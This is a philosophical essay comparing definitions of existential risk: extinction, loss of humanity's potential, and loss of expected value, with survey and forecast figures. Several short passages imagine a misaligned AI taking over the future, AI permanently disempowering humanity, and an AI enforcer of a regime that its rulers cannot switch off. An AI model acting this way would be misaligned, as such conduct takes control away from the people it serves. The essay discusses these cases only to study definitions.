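# Defining existential risk: can one definition cover both lost potential and catastrophe?

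## What is an existential catastrophe, and why does its definition matter?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's whole future, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors in a bad condition from which they never recover. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which compared humanity's fate with a single person's. People recover from some misfortunes or find ways to live with them, but Bostrom called others terminal. These include death, and also permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence, which a person survives while losing most of the life they hoped for. In his scheme, existential risks are terminal risks on a global scale.

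This rough account is good enough for most conversations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, expect the rival definitions to lead to the same verdict much of the time. The definitions do conflict in unusual cases. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys many candidate definitions and favours one, but grants that others could reasonably choose differently.

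### The risk and the catastrophe

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers on the subject often use "existential risk" for both the chance and the catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post by the researcher Michael Aird, gives an example from a paper on pandemics.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assume that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of laboratory research has "only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that one such pandemic in 10,000 would put humanity in danger. Researchers whom Aird quotes reject that reading as implausible, since surely every global pandemic carries some small risk of extinction. The calculation in the paper also makes sense only if the 1 in 10,000 is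 the chance of the catastrophe itself, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply it by the yearly chance of such a pandemic, which they put at between 0.016% and 0.8%, and present the product, between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million, as the yearly risk.

The same paper has another ambiguity that is harder to fix. A caption loosely defines existential risk as the total extinction of humanity, but the authors say their figure of 1 in 10,000 also includes cases where civilisation permanently collapses. The figure is therefore broader than the definition, and readers can't tell how much of it is the risk of extinction.

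### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Most writers on existential catastrophe have three kinds of outcome in mind. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts them by the kind of world that becomes permanent: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one whose civilisation has taken a terrible form.

Extinction is the easiest existential catastrophe to picture. For example, an asteroid strikes the Earth and nobody survives. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a collapse without recovery, in which a disaster brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors can never rebuild and their descendants live as foragers for as long as there are people. The ruined environment matters because it explains why the collapse is permanent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that one would expect survivors to rebuild eventually,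 even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. Ord's example of a permanent bad regime is "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian government gains power over the whole Earth and forces people into extremely constrained lives, with no way out for them or for anyone after them.

Greaves adds a fourth possibility, a climate that permanently supports far fewer people without bringing extinction any closer. Bostrom includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off for good, far below what technology could have achieved. He also includes a rich future run by machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

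A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, explains why such different things share one heading. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the deaths of the last 1% also mean that no later generations will live. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of normal length, over a million times as many as are alive today. A permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny could waste nearly all of that potential too. By the same reasoning, a war that killed 99% of people would not be an existential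 catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and history went on much as it would have done. Many people will find that conclusion shocking, but it follows from judging an event by its effect on the future.

### Lock-in

These outcomes differ from ordinary disasters because they last. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that the world enters a state that is extremely unlikely ever to end. *What is lock-in* quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who defines it in terms of predictable stability. On his definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That property can be bad or good, so a lasting peace could also be locked in.

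Lock-in is hard to define precisely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that the word suggests escape is impossible, whereas in some central cases escape is possible but never happens. For example, the rulers of a permanent dictatorship could change their minds and reform it, but never will. A locked-in world could also keep changing, such as by cycling between boom and bust forever. MacAskill prefers a definition by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand, and much less afterwards. He admits that this leaves no sharp line, because "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree.

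Every empire so far has fallen, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't rule out a lasting regime, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. Regimes have fallen partly because rulers die and can't fix the values of their successors, and he thinks advanced AI could remove that limit. A world government could train an AI system to enforce its constitution, keep copies in many places, and use the original to check that later versions stay loyal. Whether anyone will be able to do this is an empirical question. For the definition, it is enough that such a regime is conceivable and might be almost, but not quite, impossible to escape.

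### Who counts as "humanity"

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not just the species *Homo sapiens*, because he thinks the boundary of a biological species has no special connection with what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much, through evolution or their own technology, that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a loss. Bostrom even suggests that permanently preventing such changes might be an existential catastrophe.

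Greaves adds sentience, the capacity for experience, to intelligence. She also drops any tie to the Earth. In her view, if the planet became uninhabitable but people or their successors lived equally well elsewhere, that would not be an existential catastrophe. She cares most that the long future contains large numbers of beings whose lives go well. She allows that even a takeover by AI without feelings might not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create such beings.

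Ord puts humans at the centre for a different reason. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he writes that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Humanity's potential therefore includes the good it could do for other animals. The term "humanity" also covers any new moral agents we give rise to, but not everyone who might ever live in the universe. If humans died out, that would be an existential catastrophe in this sense even if an unrelated alien civilisation flourished.

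### Expected value

Nobody knows which future will come about, so any measure of the loss an event causes has to account for uncertainty. The standard tool is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. "Value" here means whatever is worth wanting, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In one, humanity flourishes for a very long time, which is worth 1,000 units. In the other it dies out soon, which is worth 0. If the long future has a probability of 90%, the expected value is

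0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900.

Now a nuclear war breaks out. It leaves survivors, but it cuts the probability of the long future to 30%. The expected value drops from 900 units to 300, so the war has destroyed two-thirds of it.

Whether losing two-thirds of the expected value makes the war an existential catastrophe depends on the threshold. Greaves writes α for the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to count, and says that one might set it at 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The war counts at 50% but not at 90%. She accepts this vagueness because the everyday concept is vague in the same way. The people in the example also still have a 30% chance of the full 1,000 units, so an event can destroy most of the expected value and yet turn out to do no lasting damage.

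The example gives extinction a value of zero, and Greaves builds a similar baseline into her definition. She defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A future of unrelieved misery could then have negative value, so an event that led to it could destroy more than 100% of the value at stake.

The size of the loss from human extinction also depends on who would come after us, because any loss is relative to a baseline of what would have happened otherwise. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation here. Even if none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. On these guesses, there is only about a 25% chance that our part of the universe would stay empty. If the replacements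 did as well as we would have done, the value that depends on human survival is perhaps 75% lower than it first appears.

### Why the wording matters

The leading definitions of existential catastrophe fall into two groups. Bostrom and Ord define it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, or roughly what humanity could still achieve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and later Greaves, define it as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Ord used both definitions, in works published five years apart.

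The choice of definition matters more because people attach numbers to existential risk. Bostrom reported in 2013 that those who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) reports Ord's own very rough estimate of one in six over the next hundred years. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers calculate the risk of human extinction. The article then gave odds of 10%, 20% and higher for "AI catastrophe", which may or may not mean extinction.

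Two forecasters can agree on the probability of every outcome and still report different levels of existential risk. Suppose both give a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and a further 15% chance that AI takes control for good while people live in growing comfort, with no say over where civilisation goes. If one counts only extinction, she reports a risk of 5%. If the other also counts the comfortable loss of control, he reports 20%. They will seem to disagree about the facts by a factor of four, when they differ only in what they call an existential catastrophe. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, many people who focus on the long-term future do regard that comfortable scenario as an existential catastrophe. Two people who both say 10% may also be worried about different futures, which is probably harder to spot because their numbers match.

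Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise writers to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean extinction, which would avoid some of this confusion. However, a scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites Bostrom's broad definition and then states that it will use "existential" and "extinction" risk interchangeably. Someone who sees only a quoted sentence from the review will miss that notice.

People also use the term to set priorities. Bostrom proposes that anyone who wants to benefit humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok, and what it recommends depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but would give a world government so much power that the chance of a permanent tyranny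 rose by two points. Maxipok favours the treaty if only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, but opposes it if permanent tyranny counts as well and the two outcomes don't overlap. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, and that those assumptions can distort which risks researchers put first and which policies they recommend.

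Both leading families of definitions measure an event by how much of the future it takes away. This captures the scale of the loss but leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by a catastrophe, which has a fairly clear beginning and does damage that people notice as it happens. Ord accepts that if our potential is far greater than what we have now, locking the world into its present state forever would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody suffered or noticed anything wrong. The two families also have trouble with different cases. Can one definition capture both the scale of the loss and the ordinary sense of catastrophe, while avoiding the problems of both families?

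## What do people ordinarily mean by existential risk, and is extinction enough?

The simplest way to define an existential catastrophe is as human extinction, and some writers already use the term this way. Torres's 2015 IEET essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". The word "existential" also suggests extinction, since people would still exist under a permanent dictatorship. The philosopher Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that the word doesn't suit a broader concept, but she thinks this shows at most that the broader concept deserves a different name. That concept would still need a definition.

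### What people have in mind

In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how this might inform lawmakers. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation, worked on the paper in 2022. Ordinary usage matters because courts often read an undefined word in a statute in its ordinary sense. If a law required companies to prevent "existential risks" without defining the phrase, a judge might have to decide whether a permanent loss of democracy was one.

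Most surveys on existential risk ask about extinction rather than what the term means. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) surveyed about 1,500 adults in Great Britain on the causes of human extinction. Another poll, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, asked people for the percentage chance that humans "will be wiped out" within 50 years and over other periods. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) ran experiments with 2,072 people on how to divide resources among existential risks, and quoted only the half of Bostrom's definition that concerns extinction.

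These choices are reasonable for a questionnaire, since anyone can answer a question about extinction without reading any philosophy. But they are only weak evidence of how the public understands the term, because they reflect how researchers translate it. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 5% hasn't said whether they would count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe too.

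*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in the United States and China. Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering, though they split about equally on whether it would be sudden or gradual. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations.

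So people care about the future that extinction would take away, but they also imagine a disaster. Extinction guarantees only the lost future. If people had fewer and fewer children until nobody was left, humanity would go extinct without the kind of disaster most of these participants had in mind.

In ordinary moral judgement, people also give a lot of weight to the immediate death toll. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber describe a test of Parfit's claim about peace and the two nuclear wars. They asked people to compare no catastrophe with catastrophes that immediately kill 80% and 100% of the world's population. As Parfit had predicted, a large majority found the difference between no catastrophe and 80% greater than the difference between 80% and 100%, although this judgement wasn't particularly stable.

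For most participants, the first 80% of the deaths accounted for more than half of the badness. But a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would not be existential if the survivors recovered fully. A definition based on ordinary judgements of badness would have to include it, and would lose the distinction the term was meant to draw. Ordinary usage is therefore a poor guide to which losses should count, though it can still show which events people would call catastrophes.

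Writers on AI don't agree on a usage either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives several examples. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to have used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a single article, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk without defining the term. In response, the 2025 paper reserves "existential risk" primarily for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly objects that public debate groups together mass death, the collapse of states, the destruction of technological civilisation, extinction and permanent loss of control. It therefore separates these outcomes, and it doesn't treat extinction as a synonym for existential catastrophe.

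### Definitions in forecasts and law

Forecasting surveys need a question that everyone reads the same way, and few have managed it for anything broader than extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers to three versions of the question were 5% or 10%. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

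This wording covers more than extinction, but it compares other outcomes to extinction, so each respondent has to decide whether, for example, a comfortable life under AI control would be "similarly" severe. The section reporting these answers is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so a reader who skims it will take the 5% for a forecast of extinction alone.

Other researchers have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, and also mentions a changed answer format, added wording and more than two years of AI progress. None of these answers shows how much of an estimate was for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

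The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, avoided that problem by asking about catastrophe and extinction separately. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the results for the period up to 2100:

| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) | 9.04% | 1% |
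| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe was about nine times as likely as extinction, while the experts thought it was about three times as likely. The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe and by a factor of six for extinction, so "the existential risk forecast" from the tournament is ambiguous unless the group and outcome are specified.

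Researchers who want a category wider than extinction sometimes set a minimum amount of harm. A footnote in *Extinction of the human species* gives two thresholds for a global catastrophe. The first is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and the second is the deaths of 10% of the world's population. These are fairly easy to apply. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, or roughly 3% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

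But a death toll is a poor measure of damage to the long-term future, so the 10% threshold includes some events that don't belong in the study of existential risk and excludes others that do. The world recovered from the war, while a permanent dictatorship that took power with little violence might never come near the threshold.

Legal definitions can cover much smaller harms. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses the term "serious incident" in the European Union's AI law. An incident is serious if it leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list is meant for reporting accidents, not for defining existential catastrophe, but it does show that officials need harms they can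 check for soon after an event. Nobody could check so soon whether an event had destroyed most of the value of the next billion years. A statute could at least describe extinction, although officials could not confirm it afterward.

### The case for stopping at extinction

This clarity is the best argument for the extinction definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who go on to reject it, say it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. It depends only on whether anyone is left, so nobody has to choose an α or estimate what the future would have been worth.

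The clean division also makes the mathematics easier. Suppose humanity faces three independent risks of extinction, each with a probability of 10%. To survive, it has to get through all of them, and the chance of that is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. If we can halve one of the risks to 5%, the chance of survival rises to about 77%. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths used this multiplicative structure to work out the best way of dividing resources among several risks, and then compared people's choices with it. The calculation works because survival is all or nothing. If the catastrophes could also leave humanity alive in a damaged condition, we would need to know how much each of them left behind, and whether a second one would destroy anything that the first had spared.

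The extinction definition is also descriptive, so people can apply it without deciding what is good or bad. Torres contrasts the objective criteria for the extinction of a species with Bostrom's "desirable future development", which depends on what one thinks desirable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that it could make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language.

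Another is that people with different values could share the definition. Someone who wants humanity to settle the galaxy and someone who wants it to live modestly on Earth will disagree about whether a permanent halt to technological progress would be a catastrophe, but they can agree on what extinction is, and probably on wanting to prevent it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a political version of this argument in *Democratising Risk*. They object that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't hold. They consider it undemocratic for researchers who speak on behalf of humanity to build a minority's values into their field's central term.

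Greaves isn't convinced that these considerations favour a descriptive definition. Scientists could study particular events, such as lock-in through AI, in neutral terms, and leave it to others to argue that those events would be existential catastrophes. She also thinks a descriptive definition only changes what people disagree about. They would agree on which events count but not on how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative definition they would agree that anything in the category is terrible but not on what belongs in it. She sees no clear reason to prefer either.

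Her reply seems right about philosophical discussion, where people can spell out their values. It is less persuasive for surveys and treaties, in which many people have to use the same words without discussing them first. The extinction definition has an advantage there, if it picks out the right events.

### Repairing the extinction definition

Greaves starts with the simplest definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She finds two faults in it.

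Extinction has to be premature to count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down until it can no longer support life. If our descendants lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could matter to a decision.

The definition's other fault is that it refers to a species. Like Bostrom, Greaves thinks that our descendants could become a different species without any catastrophe. She says that other beings, such as AI systems or a competing species, could also replace us without catastrophe, as long as they have what makes humans special. For her, this is that humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals and the intelligence to develop technology, which has allowed huge increases in population and living standards and might one day let them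 settle other parts of the universe. On this reasoning, the definition should refer to intelligent and sentient life.

Greaves's final version of the extinction definition is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She writes "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because people could live equally well elsewhere. Without any mention of Earth, the definition would miss the loss of humanity as long as an unrelated alien civilisation survived.

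This is a clear improvement, but it loses some of the simplicity that made extinction attractive. Torres asks what "intelligent life" means, and whether the definition would apply if humanity died out in a volcanic winter and chimpanzees survived. Chimpanzees originated on Earth, are sentient, and are intelligent by the standards of most animals, so the definition, read literally, might not apply to the death of every human. To avoid this, one has to say how intelligent the survivors must be, perhaps by requiring that they could build a civilisation. "Premature" also needs a standard. Dying out a billion years early is surely premature, but it's less obvious whether the same is true of a civilisation that could have lasted a trillion years and ended a thousand years short.

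Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a shorter definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the end of existence of our descendants". This deals with the chimpanzees, which aren't our descendants, and it covers people who have left Earth. But it leaves open whether AI systems would be our descendants, and it includes the unavoidable end of life in a dying universe. All these difficulties are manageable, and a footnote in a survey could settle most of them. A more serious problem is that even a perfect definition of extinction would leave out some of the worst outcomes.

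### The regime and the supervolcano

Cotton-Barratt and Ord show this with a case they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and no humans survive.

Under the extinction definition, the eruption most naturally counts as the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad but argue that most of the damage came earlier, when the regime took over. After that, it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

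Suppose that humanity's future was worth 1,000 units before the takeover and only 20 afterwards, and that people had already lived through half of those 20 by the time of the eruption. The takeover destroyed 980 units and the eruption destroyed 10. A definition that counts only the eruption leaves out a loss 98 times as large. The same omission made the treaty that risked a permanent tyranny look good when only extinction counted.

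A defender of the extinction definition could answer that the takeover caused the extinction, because a free civilisation might have stored enough food to survive the eruption, or settled other planets long before it. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a similar argument about permanent collapse. After such a collapse, humanity remains stuck on Earth and dies out much sooner than if it had spread into the universe. The author argues that nearly all of the lost value comes from this early end, and very little from the poorer lives people lead until then. On the largest scale, a permanent collapse can therefore count as premature extinction.

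This reply works for more cases than one might expect, possibly including Example A. But the author grants that it doesn't work for every scenario. A tyranny could spread to other planets and last as long as a free civilisation would have. The reply also fails for Greaves's case of a climate that permanently supports far fewer people, because she stipulates that the date of extinction stays the same. In both cases the loss is in how people live or how many of them there are, and a definition based only on when the last person dies can't capture that.

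### Extinction as a yardstick

One could instead keep extinction as a standard of comparison and define an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. Greaves takes this approach, and the survey of AI researchers uses a similar comparison. This definition includes the permanent tyranny while keeping a fixed reference point that everyone can understand.

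The approach assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. This follows easily from totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in all the lives ever lived, because extinction would prevent a vast number of good lives. Other moral theories can support the same conclusion, but some views in population ethics, the ethics of how many people there should be and who they are, don't clearly support it. On a simple "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off for it, so the loss of future generations doesn't count. On views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, extinction may not be bad either, since it would prevent a great deal of suffering. Some critics go further and argue that extinction would be good overall because of the harm humans do to other animals.

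The public is divided too, though less sharply. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, 68.6% of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 24.9% neither good nor bad, and 6.5% good. The Chinese results were similar.

The yardstick gives strange results for anyone who doesn't think extinction is very bad. On the simple person-affecting view, extinction today would harm about 8 billion people. A war that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad, so it would count as an existential catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a few centuries. For someone who thinks extinction would be good, even an event that leaves the world exactly as it was is worse than extinction, so it meets the definition.

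These people can still use the concept because, as Greaves points out, someone indifferent to extinction can still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster on the largest scale. They need a different measure, and which one suits them depends on why they think extinction isn't so bad. If the reason is the harm that humans do to animals, Greaves suggests measuring only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent. She offers no general solution, and goes on to assume that premature extinction would be enormously bad. That assumption is reasonable for many readers, but it means that her approach can't be neutral between moral views in the way that the plain extinction definition seemed to be.

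### What a definition should do

A better definition has to meet at least six requirements. They may conflict, because some outcomes as bad as extinction might not look like catastrophes to the people living through them.

- It should include premature extinction, which is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe.
- It should include other outcomes that are about as bad, such as a permanent tyranny, and should place the catastrophe at the takeover even if something else eventually ends the regime.
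- It should give sensible verdicts when there is a small chance of recovery. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't establish that a collapse is irreversible, and people living under a dictatorship may never know for certain that it is permanent.
- It should not count the mere news that a catastrophe has happened, or a harmless act that leads to one by a route nobody could have foreseen.
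- It should pick out something that people would recognise as a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis observes that discussions typically focus on fairly distinct events, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter. Whether the event must also be sudden is a further question.
- It should not apply to a splendid future just because an even better one was possible.

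## What goes wrong if the catastrophe is a loss of potential?

The best-known definitions cover more than extinction because they refer to what humanity could still have achieved. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom redefined it as a risk of either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the destruction, both permanent and drastic, of that life's "potential for desirable future development". In 2020 Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

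The word "premature" excludes a civilisation that dies out after achieving most of what it could. Bostrom calls that outcome an existential success. "Desirable" matters because a tyranny that spreads from planet to planet is also developing. Ord dropped the separate clause about extinction. Greaves explains that it was superfluous because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also dropped "permanent", but Greaves notes that his discussion shows he still requires permanence.

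These definitions are attractive because one phrase covers very different outcomes. Ord writes that "losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures", and those futures may or may not contain people. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas. Humanity survives in this example but loses its potential. The definitions also place the catastrophe in Example A at the regime's takeover, thousands of years before the supervolcano.

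They can even explain how a catastrophe might hurt nobody at first. Ord compares a world that gives up all further progress to a child whose parents choose not to educate her. She doesn't suffer immediately, but she may already have lost most of the life she could have had.

### How much has to go

Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's explanation that "destruction" includes nearly complete destruction, such as a collapse that leaves some remote chance of recovery. Ord leaves the thresholds vague on purpose, but he requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The two parts of this requirement set different standards. If an event destroys 60% of our potential, the greater part is gone, but the remaining 40% is more than "very little".

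Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis post, worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and prefers "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential". The 60% loss would then fall outside the definition. Aird would call it a "non-existential trajectory change", and adds that such a change can still be important. A commenter on the post thought the four extra words weren't worth adding to such a short definition. The amendment makes Ord's intention clearer, but it still gives no percentage.

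In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that such definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction must be, and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. A percentage would answer the first question only if we knew what it was a percentage of. Ord says he is making a "deliberate choice" not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

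Potential can't simply be the set of possible futures, because that set includes genocides and endless wars as well as golden ages. An event that made a future genocide impossible would shrink the set, but nobody would call that a loss. We need a way to assign the set a value, and Greaves examines three.

### The best future still possible

One option, which Ord mentions in a note, is to define potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. In Greaves's example, if you stay home from a party, you may miss the soulmate you would have met there, and the future you would have shared may become impossible. A future that has become impossible can't become possible again, so potential in this sense can never rise. Any loss of it is therefore permanent, which suits a definition that requires permanence.

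But this reading misclassifies a case that Greaves describes, the escape case. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is still about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the dictatorship is worth 0. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because a free future remains possible. Potential hasn't fallen, so on this reading the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

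Extinction causes the same problem, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. As Greaves points out, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom after its extinction. The chance is tiny, but on the best-case reading the size of the chance doesn't matter. Potential would stay at 100 whatever happened, so nothing would count as an existential catastrophe.

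A defender could count only realistic possibilities. Greaves replies that how realistic a possibility is, in any sense that matters here, depends on how probable it is. Suppose we ignore every future with a probability below 5%. The escape case now counts as a catastrophe, because we ignore the free future and potential falls from 100 to 0. But if the chance of overthrowing the regime were 6%, potential would stay at 100 and the takeover would count as no loss at all. A different cutoff would produce the same sudden jump at a different probability.

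On the best-case reading, an event can also count as a catastrophe when hardly anything is lost. Suppose the future will almost certainly be worth 100, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a paradise worth 1,000. If something then rules out the paradise, the best possible future loses 90% of its value, but the expected value falls only from 100.9 to 100. Losing a small chance of paradise is a pity, but it isn't comparable to extinction.

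### Potential as expected value

Both mistakes come from ignoring probability, so the natural remedy is to weight the value of each future by how likely it is. Suppose that in the escape case the free future is worth 100 units and every alternative is worth 0. If the free future had a probability of 90% before the takeover, the expected value was 90 units. After the takeover its probability is 1%, so the expected value is 1 unit. The takeover has destroyed about 99% of the expected value, so it clearly counts as an existential catastrophe.

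Greaves concludes that, if potential is understood correctly, a definition based on it is theoretically equivalent to one based on expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reasoned similarly in 2015, arguing that "potential isn't binary", since a regime can greatly reduce it without eliminating it, and that Bostrom's use of the word already requires assumptions about probabilities. If this is right, the two leading families of definitions are theoretically the same, and "potential" is a more vivid word for expected value.

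However, "potential" means something else in everyday use. A teacher who tells a lazy student that she has the potential to become a doctor means that she could do it if she tried. The student might have only a 2% chance of becoming one, because she never studies. Expected value accounts for her laziness, while her potential is what she could achieve without it.

### What humanity could do at its best

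Ord also considers a reading closer to the teacher's meaning, in which humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. We still weight asteroids and supervolcanoes by their probabilities, but we assume that people won't behave foolishly or wickedly.

Greaves thinks this is a mistake, since many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a permanent global dictatorship, are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well. If we assume that everyone will behave as well as possible, the dictatorship no longer counts as a catastrophe.

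Whether Greaves's objection succeeds depends on whose conduct we idealise. If "humanity" includes the dictators, she is right, because the best course is for them to free everyone the next morning, so potential is still close to 100. On this reading, potential would fall only when even repentant rulers could no longer undo what they had done, perhaps because they had handed enforcement to an AI system that they couldn't switch off.

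But we could idealise only the conduct of everyone else. In the escape case, however brave and clever the regime's subjects are, its technology could still keep their chance of overthrowing it to about 1%. Their potential is then about 1 unit, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe. Similarly, when we say what a prisoner can achieve, we consider what she can do in her cell and don't assume that the jailer will unlock the door.

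"Best" would also have to mean best given what people know. Suppose the regime will fall if its subjects revolt on one particular day out of the next 100, but they cannot tell which day and can try only once. If we assume that they take the course of action that would in fact work, which is to revolt on the right day, their potential is back at 100. But given what they know, the best they can do is pick a day at random, which gives them a 1% chance.

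With these two restrictions, the reading handles the escape case, but we still have to decide who belongs to "everyone else". A dictator and a small inner circle are easy to separate from the rest, but a regime might also depend on millions of guards and informers, who could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. If we idealise their conduct, the regime falls within weeks. If we don't, we exclude a large part of the population from the "humanity" whose potential we are measuring.

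Some bad futures have no oppressors. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some important form of injustice. If everyone supports the arrangement, the only people whose conduct we could idealise are the believers themselves. Idealised believers would reform their world at once, so the calculation would no longer include the dystopia. Greaves's objection can therefore be answered for an ordinary dictatorship, but it still applies when a whole population keeps itself in a bad state.

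### When is a loss permanent?

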